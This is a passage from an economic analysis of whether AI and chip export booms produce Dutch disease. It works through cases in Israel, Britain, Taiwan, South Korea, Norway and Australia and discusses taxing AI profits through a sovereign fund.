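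Exporters themselves are gloomier. The Manufacturers' Association warned that a strong shekel could cost exporters about $10 billion a year, according to All Israel News' *Israeli manufacturers warn stronger shekel threatens jobs, risks brain drain*. That would be about 6% of exports. In surveys cited by Ynet, about 40% of exporters and 55% of technology firms said they might expand abroad. Calcalist reports that industrial companies are moving production lines out of Israel and says official statistics support this, but it doesn't say how many plants or jobs are involved.

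Official figures show earlier hints of pressure. From August to October 2025, hours worked in industry fell at an annual rate of 4%, although the number of jobs was stable, according to Lokmat Times' *Israel sees 6.1% increase in Industrial Production* (2025). Closures can also take longer than a year, and the dollar was worth more than 3 shekels again soon after the shekel's June peak. The evidence up to mid-2026 fits stagnation among ordinary exporters better than a collapse, and the strong shekel was only one of several possible reasons.

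### When the booming industry is squeezed too

Israel's technology companies sell mostly in dollars and pay most of their staff in shekels. A strong shekel therefore hurts them as much as it hurts a furniture maker. The table uses a hypothetical software company that earns $100 million a year abroad, spends NIS 260 million in Israel and spends $15 million elsewhere.

| Shekels per dollar | Costs in Israel | Profit |
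|---|---|---|
| 3.70 (April 2025) | $70 million | $15 million |
| 3.10 (April 2026) | $84 million | $1 million |
| 2.80 (June 2026 low) | $93 million | −$8 million |
| 3.38 (25 November 2026) | $77 million | $8 million |

The same move from 3.7 to 2.8 shekels to the dollar would barely affect a rich gas field. If gas sells for 10 cents a unit and costs 2 cents to produce, the move raises the cost to about 2.6 cents. The gas company also can't move its field, whereas a software company can hire its next engineer in Poland.

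The Innovation Authority calculated that the fall in the average dollar rate from 3.7 shekels in 2024 to 3.45 in 2025 reduced high-tech GDP by NIS 21 billion, or 1.1% of Israel's GDP. That is almost exactly $85 billion multiplied by the change of 0.25 shekels, so the calculation assumes that companies did not change their prices or what they sold.

Israeli technology jobs have moved abroad. Private technology companies employed 69% of their staff in Israel in January 2019 and 62% in March 2026. In 2025 the number of research and development workers in Israel fell by about 3,500, the first fall in a decade. The currency is only part of the reason, since the shift continued while the shekel was weak in 2023 and 2024. The war drove some engineers to emigrate, and AI tools now do some of the programming. When Wix, which sells website-building software, announced it would dismiss 1,000 people,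 a fifth of its staff, it cited its shekel costs. AI tools were also threatening its product, according to a column in The Jerusalem Post.

In Corden and Neary's model, the booming sector can afford higher wages because the boom has made it more productive. Much of the shekel's rise in 2025 and 2026 came from lower war risk and hedging, so Israeli technology firms had no matching productivity gain to offset it and were partly a lagging sector. Had their own exports pushed up the shekel, the squeeze on them would have slowed its rise, because firms that hire abroad convert fewer dollars into shekels. An AI company in a small country would be less exposed to a rising currency than a software company, because its largest cost is computing, which it would often pay for in dollars.

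### What exporters asked for and what they got

Manufacturers wanted an emergency plan, lower interest rates and large dollar purchases by the Bank of Israel. They also proposed that pension funds sell their dollars directly to the bank instead of on the market. Ron Tomer, a former president of the Manufacturers' Association, suggested temporary grants to improve efficiency and targeted tax relief.

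The central bank intervened little in the currency market. It bought $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the institutions sold. In 2021 it had announced a $30 billion programme. Its governor, Amir Yaron, said that "the central bank is not meant to change basic economic forces", according to Globes' *Shekel gains sharply despite interest rate cut*. Some economists told Calcalist that buying dollars had become harder because the United States now criticises countries that do so.

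The Bank of Israel cut its interest rate from 4.5% in November 2025 to 3.25% by the autumn of 2026. The main reason was low inflation, which had dropped to 1.5% partly because the strong shekel made imports cheaper (Ynet's *Bank of Israel cuts interest rate to 3.25% in surprise move*). The shekel kept rising despite the early cuts.

The government's help went to the technology industry. The Jerusalem Post column describes a package of about NIS 1.6 billion, or 0.08% of GDP. About NIS 1 billion is for quick support to start-ups, including grants that should keep those with a year's money or less going for roughly another six months. This reverses the usual remedy for Dutch disease, which is to protect the lagging sector from the booming one. The package is reasonable if the strong currency is temporary and might put young companies with good products out of business, but it doesn't help exporters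 outside technology, such as pump makers.

Exporters eventually got more relief from the markets than from the government. By 25 November the dollar had regained almost two-thirds of its fall from 3.7 to 2.8 shekels. Inflation was now the worry, and the shekel's slide was a key reason the Bank of Israel did not cut rates again that week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Dollar shortage at Israeli banks pushes US currency to 14-month high*.

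### The City of London and British factories

Britain's services boom is older. In October 1986 the London Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions and opened to foreign banks, changes that traders called the Big Bang. By 2007 Britain's trade surplus in financial services was roughly 2% to 3% of GDP. Over the same two decades, manufacturing employment fell from about 5 million to 3 million.

Nicholas Shaxson and John Christensen, who campaign against tax havens, argued in *The Finance Curse* (2013) that an oversized finance industry harms the rest of an economy much as oil can. They said that money flowing into London pushes up the pound and property prices, and that banks outbid engineering firms for graduates. The pound's history partly fits this argument. Its value against the currencies of Britain's trading partners rose by about a quarter between 1996 and 1998 and stayed high for most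 of the next decade. Baker, Epstein and Montecino, in *The UK's Finance Curse?* (2018), estimated that too much finance cost Britain £4.5 trillion of output between 1995 and 2015. They attributed £1.8 trillion of this to the banking crisis and £2.7 trillion to skills and capital that would have been more productive in other industries.

The £2.7 trillion is the part that resembles Dutch disease, but it is weaker than the rest. It relies on studies of many countries which found that growth slows once finance passes a certain size. In 2015, William Cline of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, showed that the same method would also imply that countries can have too many doctors or telephones. Rich countries have more finance, doctors and telephones, and they grow more slowly for other reasons.

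The timing also fits the theory poorly. British factories suffered their worst losses around 1980, when North Sea oil and high interest rates both supported the pound. In the late 1990s, British interest rates were again higher than those on the continent. France, which has no financial centre of London's size, also lost much of its manufacturing. When the pound fell by about a quarter after 2007, manufacturing's share of the British economy did not recover. That could mean finance was never the main problem, or that the lost industries could not return, like the machine-tool makers in Krugman's model.

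A rough calculation suggests that finance did some harm to other British exporters but was not the main cause of manufacturing's decline. If each pound of finance income cost other exporters 30 to 90 pence, as in past resource booms, a finance surplus of 2.5% of GDP would have cost them 0.8% to 2.3% of GDP. Manufacturing shrank from about a sixth of the British economy in the mid-1990s to about a tenth in 2007, a fall of more than 6% of GDP. Even if manufacturers had borne the whole loss, finance would account for at most a little over a third of their decline.

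## What do the chip booms in Taiwan and South Korea show?

Taiwan and South Korea have had the largest AI export booms so far. Both sell AI hardware, mainly chips and servers, and neither is a large seller of AI services. Their booms show what happens when AI brings in a lot of money relative to the size of the economy, but not what income from foreign subscriptions would do to a country. Taiwan's current account surplus grew by $67 billion in 2025, or about 7% of its GDP, while American exports of AI services are worth about 0.12% of US GDP.

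That raised the surplus from 14.1% of GDP in 2024 to about 19.5%, according to TrendForce's *AI Exports Push Taiwan’s Current Account Surplus Close to 20% of GDP* (2026). Goldman Sachs thinks it could pass 20% in 2026. In the economy of 100, people spend the whole windfall and the trade balance doesn't improve. The Taiwanese have instead put most of the extra money into foreign assets, so the spending effect should do little harm to other exporters. Yet many of them have done badly.

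### Taiwan's older industries

AI hardware makes up about 80% of Taiwan's exports, up from half before the pandemic, according to an article by Henry Storey for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Outside chips and AI servers, exports have fallen by 40% since 2022, and factory output has fallen similarly. Makers of machinery, metals and chemicals face fierce Chinese competition and struggle to match technology manufacturers' wages.

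Taiwan's central bank argued in June 2026 that the country's chip boom is not causing Dutch disease (Pan and Huang, 2026, *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears*). It said that Dutch factories had few links to the gas industry and learned little from it, whereas Taiwan's older manufacturers have joined the AI supply chain. Nan Ya Plastics, for example, now makes more of the glass fibre cloth used in AI equipment, and its exports rose by 13% in the first five months of 2026. Exports from traditional industries as a whole rose by 7.7%.

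The central bank's figure and Storey's can both be right. If exports fall from 100 to 60 and then rise by 7.7%, they reach about 65, recovering less than an eighth of the loss. Price changes probably exaggerate both the fall and the rise. Metals and chemicals were expensive in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the conflict with Iran pushed up the price of oil-based products such as plastics in 2026. But price changes can't explain the fall in factory output.

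Nan Ya is in much the same position as the American factories that supplied the oil industry. The AI boom helps firms in Taiwan's AI supply chain, but not a screw maker that sells to furniture factories in Europe.

A strong currency can't explain much of the decline. Between 2020 and October 2025, the Taiwan dollar rose only 4% against the currencies of Taiwan's trading partners, according to the central bank's *Statement Regarding The Economist’s Piece “The Hidden Risks in Taiwan’s Boom”*. On the same measure, the yen fell 27%, largely because Japanese interest rates were so low. Taiwan's machine-tool makers compete closely with Japanese ones, and these shifts allowed the Japanese firms to cut their prices by more than a quarter relative to Taiwanese prices without earning less in yen. That would have hurt the Taiwanese firms even without a chip boom.

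American tariffs explain only the last part of the decline, because the sweeping ones began in April 2025. Chinese competition has lasted much longer. In *Semiconductors*, a University of Nottingham paper, Reilly calculates that Taiwan's non-chip exports had already shrunk by 1.8% between 2010 and 2020. He blames the chip industry for crowding out other industries even without a strong currency, and cites evidence that it pays about 40% more than the average Taiwanese wage. But he also describes how Taiwanese manufacturers moved production to China after 2001. The electronics maker Foxconn alone has a workforce there equal to a tenth of Taiwan's. When a plant moves to China, its exports count as China's, whatever happens in the chip industry.

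None of these sources shows how much each cause contributed to the 40% fall. Chinese competition probably explains more of it than the chip industry does, because German machinery makers have also lost ground to Chinese rivals without a chip boom at home. The chip industry's demand for engineers is probably a smaller cause, because the industry employs relatively few people.

### "Formosan flu"

Taiwan's currency may have stayed cheap because the authorities kept it that way, as The Economist argued in November 2025. Using Big Mac prices adjusted for differences in income, the magazine found that the Taiwan dollar was 55% undervalued against the American dollar. It argued that Taiwan had avoided Dutch disease by holding its currency down for decades, but had developed a different problem, which it called "Formosan flu" after an old name for the island.

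The Economist's list of symptoms includes weak purchasing power, expensive housing and growing financial risk. A cheap currency makes imported food and foreign holidays expensive. The new money that a central bank issues to buy dollars can lower interest rates and push up house prices. Life insurers add to the financial risk because they own American bonds but owe their customers Taiwan dollars, so a sudden rise in the currency would leave them with large losses.

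The central bank denies suppressing the currency. It says that hamburger prices are a poor guide to exchange rates, and that iPhone prices imply the Taiwan dollar is 17% overvalued. It also says it sold more US dollars than it bought in each year from 2022 to 2024, about $32 billion in total. Trade accounts for only about 5% of foreign exchange turnover in Taiwan, so the bank thinks financial flows largely determine the exchange rate.

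The hamburger and iPhone prices are consistent with each other. An iPhone is tradable and has a similar price everywhere, while much of a hamburger's price covers local wages and rent. If hamburgers are cheap and iPhones are not, non-traded goods are cheap relative to tradable ones. Dutch disease would instead make non-traded goods relatively expensive, so The Economist's description of Taiwan fits the evidence on prices.

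The 5% figure is a weaker argument than it looks, because much of the turnover in any currency consists of trades that cancel out within days. A steady one-way flow of export income can move the exchange rate even if it is a small share of the total.

The bank's argument is stronger for its recent purchases. In 2025 it bought a net $7.7 billion of foreign currency, equal to 0.8% of GDP and about 4% of the current account surplus, and private investors sent far more money abroad than it did. However, it bought $13.25 billion in the first half of the year, mostly in May, when the currency was under pressure to rise quickly, and its reserves of about $600 billion imply that it bought far more than it sold in earlier decades.

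Taiwan's surplus was almost a fifth of GDP, even after the country had paid for its imports. Dino Wei, who works in information technology, argued in the Taipei Times that chips can't cause Dutch disease because the chipmaker TSMC has to buy so many machines and materials abroad. These purchases do reduce Taiwan's income from each dollar of exports, but the surplus already accounts for them.

### South Korea's price boom

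South Korean exports rose by 68.7% in the year to August 2026, and the share of chips in them went from 25.9% to 47.5%, according to Financial News' *Only Semiconductors Are Booming, While Domestic Demand Is Slumping* (2026). These figures make it possible to calculate what happened to everything else:

| Total exports in August 2025 = 100 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25.9 | 80.1 |
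| All other exports | 74.1 | 88.6 |
| Total | 100 | 168.7 |

On this evidence, the chip boom did not shrink other exports, which grew by about 20%. But some of those exports are also part of the AI boom, such as storage drives for data centres, and others grew only because prices rose. The Bank of Korea's *경제상황 평가(2026년 7월)* (2026) ("Economic assessment, July 2026") separates prices from volumes for the first five months of the year. Exports of refined oil rose by 32% in value but fell by 5% in volume. Machinery and car exports barely changed in volume, with machinery up 0.4% and cars down 0.2%.

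South Korea's chip exports rose by 54 in the table. Past resource booms are estimated to have reduced other exports by 30 to 90 cents for each extra dollar of resource exports. At that rate, the chip boom would have reduced South Korea's other exports by 16 to 49. This would mean that without the boom, those exports would have grown by at least 41% in a year. That is hard to believe, so the loss per dollar must have been much smaller in South Korea.

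Most of the windfall came from higher prices. Real gross domestic income measures what a country's output can buy, so it grows faster than GDP when export prices rise relative to import prices. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea's real income was 13.2% higher than a year earlier, while its GDP was 3.8% higher, according to Choi's *The ‘price’ of semiconductor determines the signs of recovery in domestic demand*. The gap was the widest since records began in 1960. In the second quarter, real income was up 15.6%, the most since 1988, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Q2 Real GDP Up 0.6% Quarter-on-Quarter, Far Surpassing Forecasts*. The first-quarter gap implies a windfall of about 9% of GDP, nearly twice the windfall in the economy of 100. In Norway, price booms helped other industries less than volume booms did.

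### The Bank of Korea's warning

In July, the Bank of Korea warned of a "semiconductor Dutch disease", in which capital and labour would become increasingly concentrated in one industry if the boom persisted. The Korea Times also quotes the bank as saying that the chip industry "still relies on imports for about 60 percent of its manufacturing equipment". South Korean toolmakers therefore get fewer orders from the boom than Norwegian suppliers got from oil.

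According to Choi, the bank's report found that IT manufacturing, which includes chips, accounts for 51% of manufacturing output but only 2.6% of all jobs. Factories employ about 15% of South Korean workers, so IT has a larger share of factory jobs, roughly one in six. Chips alone accounted for 16.7% of manufacturing value added and 5% of manufacturing jobs in 2024, according to The Korea Times (2026). By either measure, the industry employs too few people to leave other factories without workers.

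The bank was more worried about spending. In the past, when cheaper imports improved the terms of trade, households treated the gain as temporary and saved it. But higher export prices raise wages and lead people to expect further gains, so they spend more.

Bonuses are one way for the money to reach households. In June the bank said that large bonuses at chip companies could fuel inflation if they led to higher wages in other industries, according to Financial News' *Wage increases, including semiconductor bonuses, are fueling inflation* (2026). Overall wage growth is already well above that of earlier periods when the terms of trade improved, but this doesn't prove that the raises have spread to other industries. If IT workers earn twice the average and receive bonuses worth half their pay, average pay rises by about 2.5% even when nobody else gets a raise.

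The bank's view changed as the boom went on. In February it thought growth was too uneven to push up prices much, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Shaped Growth Slows Momentum Spread... Limits Inflationary Impact of Economic Recovery*. By August core inflation, which leaves out volatile items such as energy, had reached 3.3%, and the bank had raised its interest rate twice, from 2.5% to 3%. IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026) reports that the bank expected chip profits to lead to higher wages, retail spending and property purchases.

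Property prices have risen first. In the last week of August, flat prices in Yeongtong, a district of the South Korean chip city of Suwon, rose 0.65%, compared with 0.19% in the surrounding province. At that pace, they would rise 40% in a year. The president's policy chief has also warned that the chip windfall could end up in property, according to The Next Web's *Korea’s policy chief warns chip windfall could inflate housing*.

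Shops benefited less from the boom. Retail sales fell by 2.4% in July, and youth unemployment rose to 6.8%. The spending effect had therefore begun by late summer, but mostly in housing and around the chip factories.

As in Taiwan, ordinary exporters had other problems. The Bank of Korea says that manufacturing outside IT has been flat for a long time because of Chinese competition and American tariffs. South Korea's trade with China has gone from surplus to deficit since the 2010s, according to KDI's *Korea’s Trade Structure since 2010 and Implications for Economic Security* (2026), so Chinese competition was growing well before the AI boom. AMRO, which monitors East and South-East Asian economies, also finds in its *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (2026) that tariffs have hurt exports other than chips.

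In South Korea, factory jobs are falling while service jobs grow, as would be expected with Dutch disease. But the Bank of Korea attributes the lost factory jobs to automation and China, and most of the new service jobs to an ageing population that needs care.

### Why the currencies stayed weak

A current account surplus strengthens a currency only if someone converts the money into it. If a chip company earns $1 million and leaves it in an American bank, or a Taiwanese family uses its dividends to buy American shares, demand for the local currency doesn't rise on balance.

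Taiwan's residents invested most of the country's current account surplus abroad. In 2025 their purchases of foreign assets exceeded foreigners' purchases of Taiwanese assets by $155 billion, according to TrendForce, not counting the central bank's reserves. That is 86% of the surplus. Taiwanese companies are also building factories abroad, and TSMC alone is investing more than $250 billion in the United States.

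Life insurers matter even more for the currency. They own more than $700 billion of foreign assets and hedge part of them against exchange-rate changes by selling dollars in advance. In late 2025 regulators let them spread currency gains and losses on some bonds over many years, so they needed less hedging to keep their reported profits steady. The hedged share fell from 60% in September 2025 to about 45% in February 2026.

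Insurers may have reduced demand for the Taiwan dollar by as much as $105 billion (15% of $700 billion) in five months, about fourteen times what the central bank bought in all of 2025. Israeli pension funds had done the opposite, which drove up the shekel. The Taiwanese insurers also took on more risk. If the US dollar fell by 10% against the Taiwan dollar, they would lose about $39 billion on the unprotected 55%, or 3% of all their assets.

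South Korea's won was weaker still. In early June 2026 it was about 11% lower against the dollar than a year before and at its weakest since the 2008 financial crisis, although exports had just grown at their fastest rate since 1984. *How the AI chip boom made South Korea a victim* (Spiro, 2026) links the won's weakness to expensive oil and gas imports and to foreign investors pulling out.

Foreign investors can explain why the won was weaker than the surplus implied. Energy can't, because the surplus already accounts for what the country pays for it. South Korean shares had more than doubled since January, and when shares rise that much, some foreign funds sell to keep their holdings in proportion. Suppose a fund worth $1 billion keeps 10% of its money in South Korea. If its shares there double and nothing else changes, it holds $200 million in South Korea, but 10% of the fund is now only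 $110 million. It sells $90 million of shares and converts the won into dollars. A boom in chip shares can therefore weaken the currency of the country that makes the chips.

The national accounts also suggest that South Koreans had hardly begun to spend the windfall. Better chip prices had brought in 9.4% of a quarter's GDP, or about $45 billion, given annual GDP of about $1.9 trillion. The current account surplus was $74 billion in the first quarter of 2026, some $50 billion more than in an average quarter of the first half of 2025, so the country as a whole had saved about as much as it had gained from chip prices.

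### The won recovers

On 1 September Goldman Sachs found that the currencies of South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia had done better than those of Asian countries that export less AI hardware. The bank's explanation, reported in *Asian currencies boosted by AI exports* (Ruberry, 2026), is that manufacturers were converting their US dollars. The comparison was with other Asian currencies, so it doesn't conflict with the weakness against the US dollar earlier in the year. In late July the Taiwan dollar was still 3.6% lower against the US dollar than in mid-December.

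The won then rose strongly. The rates below come from three EconoTimes articles, *South Korean Dollar-Won Rate Closes at 1,324.6, Near 2026 Low* (2026), *South Korean Won Reaches Strongest 2026 Close at 1,323.1 Per Dollar* (2026) and *South Korean Won Strengthens for Second Session* (2026), and from The Korea Herald's *S. Korean won weakens slightly against US dollar* (2026). The last column shows what an exporter receives for a car that sells for $30,000.

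| 2026 | Won per dollar | Income from the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | 1,555.8 | 46.7 million won |
| 26 October | 1,323.1 | 39.7 million won |
| 27 November | 1,337.9 | 40.1 million won |
| 1 December | 1,326.1 | 39.8 million won |

The won gained 17% in five months, and the carmaker's income fell by 15%. On 3 December the won reached its highest level in 26 months as exporters sold dollars, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean won hits 26-month high against US dollar* (2026).

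Export income explains the won's rise better than it explains the movements of the American dollar or the shekel. The dollar was also rising in the autumn, so the won's gain wasn't due only to a weak dollar. AI shares fell sharply between early October and 20 November, but the won hardly moved between the end of October and the end of November, as one would expect if foreign customers were still paying for chips. Higher South Korean interest rates probably helped too.

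At its new level, the won was about as strong as it had been in the autumn of 2024, before the chip boom. Carmakers had lost the benefit of an unusually favourable exchange rate, but the new rate was not yet exceptionally bad for them.

### Which links held

| Step in the model | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Income from abroad surges | Yes | Yes, mostly through higher chip prices |
| People spend it at home | Little, since most of the money went abroad | Little at first, then on housing near chip factories |
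| Currency rises | By 4.5% against the dollar in 2025, but it fell back by July 2026 | Only after early July 2026 |
| The boom draws workers from other industries | Some skilled workers | Few workers |
| Other exporters shrink | Yes, but probably more because of China | They stagnated, and China and tariffs explain much of it |

The spending effect was the weakest part of the Dutch disease mechanism because of saving, not anything peculiar to chips. Companies, insurers and households saved in much the same way as Norway's oil fund, but for their own reasons.

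Private saving protects other exporters less reliably than a state fund can, because private owners can all convert their dollars at once, while a fund can follow a rule about how much money to bring home each year. Taiwan's central bank intervened in May 2025 because of upward pressure on the currency, and the won value of South Korean exporters' dollar sales fell 15% within five months. A manufacturer may need years to adapt to a change that large.

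## Could a tax on AI profits, saved abroad, offset the effect?

Taiwan's companies, insurers and households put most of the chip income into foreign assets, which weakened the spending effect. A government can get the same result by taxing the booming sector's profits and investing the money abroad, as Norway does with its oil industry. The tax protects other exporters only if neither the government nor anyone else spends the money at home.

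### Taxing the windfall in the economy of 100

In the economy of 100, people spend the whole windfall of 5 and manufacturing shrinks by 10%. Suppose the government instead taxes away 3 of the windfall and uses it to buy foreign shares and bonds. People have 2 left and spend 60% of it, or 1.2, on non-traded goods. Manufacturing then shrinks by 1.2, or 4%.

| What happens to the windfall of 5 | Extra demand for non-traded goods | Fall in manufacturing |
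|---|---|---|
| People spend it all | 3.0 | 10% |
| The government taxes 21% and saves it abroad | 2.4 | 8% |
| The government taxes 60% and saves it abroad | 1.2 | 4% |
| The government taxes 78% and saves it abroad | 0.7 | 2% |
| The government taxes 60% and gives it back to households | 3.0 | 10% |
| The government taxes 60% and hires nurses and teachers | 4.2 | 14% |

The 21% is the US corporate tax rate, and the 78% is Norway's tax rate on oil profits. The last row is worse for factories than no tax at all because governments mostly buy non-traded services such as nursing, though voters may still prefer those services to the factories.

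A fund also pays out eventually. If the boom lasts ten years and the government saves 3 a year, the fund reaches 30. At a return of 3% after inflation, the government can spend 0.9 a year permanently, and manufacturing stays about 2% smaller than it would have been without the boom. Without the fund, manufacturing would be 10% smaller for ten years and could then recover fully if its lost industries came back.

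In the earlier machine-tool example, the country lost the industry because a 15% rise in wages made its machine tools more expensive to produce than foreign ones. If a fund had kept the rise to 6%, the labour cost would have reached only 98% of the foreign cost, and the industry would have stayed.

Saving the tax abroad does little about the resource movement effect. AI companies would still bid for electricians and grid connections.

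### Norway's oil fund

Norway discovered a huge oil field in 1969 and passed its petroleum tax law in 1975, but made the first deposit in its oil fund only in 1996. A former governor of its central bank, who gave this history to an Irish parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2023), said that Norway had many problems with its oil income in the 1970s and 1980s, and that it invests the fund abroad partly to avoid Dutch disease.

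The Norwegian state takes 78% of each additional krone of oil profit, according to Norskpetroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*. On a profit of 100 kroner, a company pays 22 in ordinary company tax, then a special tax of 71.8% on the remaining 78, which is another 56.

Such a high rate need not deter drilling, because the state also bears most of the cost. Suppose a company spends 100 kroner on a well. It can deduct the whole amount from its special tax base at once, which saves it 71.8 kroner and reduces its own stake to 28.2. If the well later brings in 120 kroner, the special tax takes 71.8% of that and leaves the company with 33.8. That is a 20% return on its stake, the same as it would have earned without the special tax. If the company has no profit to deduct the cost from, the state pays it the 71.8 kroner the next year.

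The Norwegian state earns petroleum income from ownership as well as tax. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* puts that income for 2025 at NOK 656 billion (Norwegian kroner), of which 57% came from taxes on profits. Most of the rest came from the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields, and some from dividends paid by Equinor, an oil company that is two-thirds state-owned.

The fund receives all this income and may invest it only abroad. Money can leave the fund only as a general transfer to the state budget. The former central bank governor said officials had feared that a fund with its own spending programmes would become a second budget, open to lobbying by companies and other interest groups.

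A spending rule limits the transfers, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, this was 4% of the fund from 2001 and has been 3% since 2017. The government can spend more in a slump and should spend less in a boom.

Spending under the rule has become large because the fund has grown so much. The fund held NOK 22 trillion, or about $2.3 trillion, at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) forecast that the government would spend NOK 579 billion of fund money that year. That was 2.7% of the fund but 12.6% of the GDP of mainland Norway, which excludes oil and gas. Relative to GDP, that is two and a half times the windfall in the economy of 100.

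Norway therefore still has a large spending effect. The 579 billion is more than the 521 billion that the government expected in late 2025 to receive from petroleum in 2026, although the conflict with Iran has since raised oil prices. The fund has mainly changed the timing, by letting the spending build up over decades and separating it from each year's oil price. This has given exporters time to adapt, but they still face higher costs.

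A rule based on the fund's value also has a weakness, because a jump in share prices raises the amount the government can spend. The IMF reports that the fund grew from about 400% of mainland GDP in 2023 to 490% in 2024, so 3% of the fund rose from 12% of mainland GDP to almost 15%. The government is supposed to spread such changes over several years.

### Australia's mining tax

Australia tried to tax the excess profits from its mining boom and collected almost nothing. The government announced the tax in May 2010. Mining companies campaigned against it, and the government replaced it with a weaker version, the Minerals Resource Rent Tax, which it had negotiated with the three largest companies. The new tax took effect on 1 July 2012 and applied mainly to iron ore and coal, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 27 2013–14*.

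The tax was meant to exempt normal profits. According to The Conversation, it applied to profits above a return on capital equal to the long-term government bond rate plus 7 percentage points. A special allowance reduced the tax rate from 30% to 22.5%.

Two features protected established mines. Companies could value their existing assets at the market price of May 2010 instead of at cost, and they could subtract the royalties they already paid to Australia's states. Suppose a mine cost A$1 billion (Australian dollars) to build but was worth A$5 billion in 2010, because investors expected high ore prices. It earns A$500 million a year and pays A$75 million in royalties. In simplified form, the calculation is:

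| A$ million a year | Assets valued at cost | Assets valued at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 500 | 500 |
| Write-off over 25 years | 40 | 200 |
| Taxable profit | 460 | 300 |
| Tax at 22.5% | 104 | 68 |
| Still due after subtracting royalties | 29 | 0 |

The mine's market price was high because it included the rent investors expected. The government let companies deduct that price, which exempted most of the rent it wanted to tax. Established miners would owe much tax only if ore prices rose above what investors had expected in 2010.

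The government had forecast A$2 billion for the first year, but the tax raised A$126 million in the first six months, according to Mining Weekly's *False start fuels speculation Australia’s resource rent tax may not materialise*. Ministers blamed falling ore prices, but the head of the Treasury told a Senate inquiry that the A$2 billion estimate already accounted for changes in prices, exchange rates and royalties, according to the Parliament of Australia. The inquiry found that the Treasury had been unable to cost the market-value option properly.

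Revenue from the tax stayed low even when miners' profits rose. *Australia's mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint* reports that the combined profits of the three big iron ore miners rose by 81% in the second half of 2013, yet only one of them, BHP, had to pay the tax. In the June quarter of 2014 the tax raised A$600,000, according to Mining Weekly's *MRRT raised 'next to no revenue' over the past 3 months*. A new government repealed it that year. By then it had raised A$340 million, according to a government statement reposted in ANDEV's *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax*.

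Even a successful tax would have hurt Australian manufacturers and other non-mining exporters, while making Australians richer, because the government never planned to save the money. It promised payments to families and people on low incomes, and tax relief for companies, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Minerals Resource Rent Tax*. Without the tax, most of the profit would have gone to the mines' foreign owners. In the earlier example where foreigners took four-fifths of the windfall, manufacturing shrank by only 2%. If the government takes 30% of the whole windfall and gives it to households, residents have 2.2 times as much to spend, and manufacturing shrinks by 4.4%.

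### Is a fund out of reach for AI?

Angeloni concludes that the "sovereign wealth fund route is unavailable" for AI. Dutch gas revenue went largely to the state, which could set it aside, but AI's gains go to a small group of people through the rising value of their shares in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange.

This reflects the present tax system more than it reflects AI. Norway's state received oil money because parliament passed a tax law and the state took stakes in the fields. Governments can take stakes in technology companies too. In August 2025 the American government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. Angeloni's point about unlisted shares will also matter less once companies such as Anthropic go public, because their shares will then have a market price and be easy to sell.

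Norway had two advantages that no government has with AI. It owned the oil before any company arrived, and the companies couldn't move it. An AI company builds its model with its own money and can do its next project in another country.

There is also not much to tax yet. In the earlier example, chip designers and cloud companies made 25 cents of profit from each dollar a foreign customer spent. On $36 billion of AI services exports, that is $9 billion a year. A 50% tax on that profit would raise $4.5 billion, or 0.015% of American GDP. If AI companies earned the $2.4 trillion of additional foreign revenue in Hausmann and Velasco's forecast and kept 20% as profit, the same tax would raise $240 billion, or 0.8% of today's GDP, which would be enough to build a large fund.

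Norway's experience is a reason to pass the law early, though. The country took more than two decades to start its fund, and it could wait that long because the oil lasted. An AI company's technical lead may not last nearly as long.

### Taxing excess profits

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood make the case for taxing rent, the profit above the normal, risk-adjusted return that investors need. Taxing the normal return reduces investment, but taxing only the rent doesn't change what investors build. In theory, a government can tax only the rent by letting companies deduct all investment immediately but not their interest payments, as in Norway's special tax.

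Risk makes rent hard to measure. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $150 billion. The winner appears to have made $140 billion of rent, but the investors as a group gained only $50 billion. If the government takes 70% of the winner's gain, or $98 billion, the group loses money and would have little reason to invest in the next ten. If the government also refunds 70% of the $90 billion lost on the other nine, it keeps $35 billion, which is 70% of the group's true gain.

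The refunds would be hard to defend in public. At a 50% rate, the government would owe OpenAI more than $5 billion for its loss in the third quarter of 2026. If the government instead only let companies deduct losses from later profits, it would collect little from OpenAI for years, and start-ups that failed would get nothing for their losses. For now, chip designers and cloud companies are a better source of revenue because they already make large profits. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing the rents of producers of computing power would be efficient.

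Australia's market-value rule would do even more damage to a tax on AI profits. Angeloni puts the value created ahead of Anthropic's share sale at $2 trillion. If Anthropic could deduct that sum over 25 years, it would deduct $80 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

How much a rent tax deters investment depends partly on how investors expect to be taxed in future. Keating argues in *The mining tax debacle* that such a tax can't deter investment at all, noting that Australia's oil and gas industry invested massively under a similar tax for nearly thirty years. His example is only partly convincing, because oil and gas prices rose a good deal in that time and companies might have invested even more without the tax. It also concerns deposits that companies can't move. In AI, much of what looks like rent is the reward for earlier research. A new tax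 on existing models wouldn't undo that research, but investors would expect the next model to be taxed the same way and might fund less research for it. Norway's 78% rate would therefore be risky for AI unless the government also shared research costs and losses as fully as Norway does.

### Profits booked in other countries

Oil companies often sell to their own subsidiaries, and could avoid tax in Norway by charging them too little. Norwegian authorities prevent this by setting the taxable price themselves, based on what independent buyers pay for similar oil. AI has no such benchmark price. If an American company licenses its best model to its Irish subsidiary, nobody else has bought the same rights, so tax officials have little to compare the price with.

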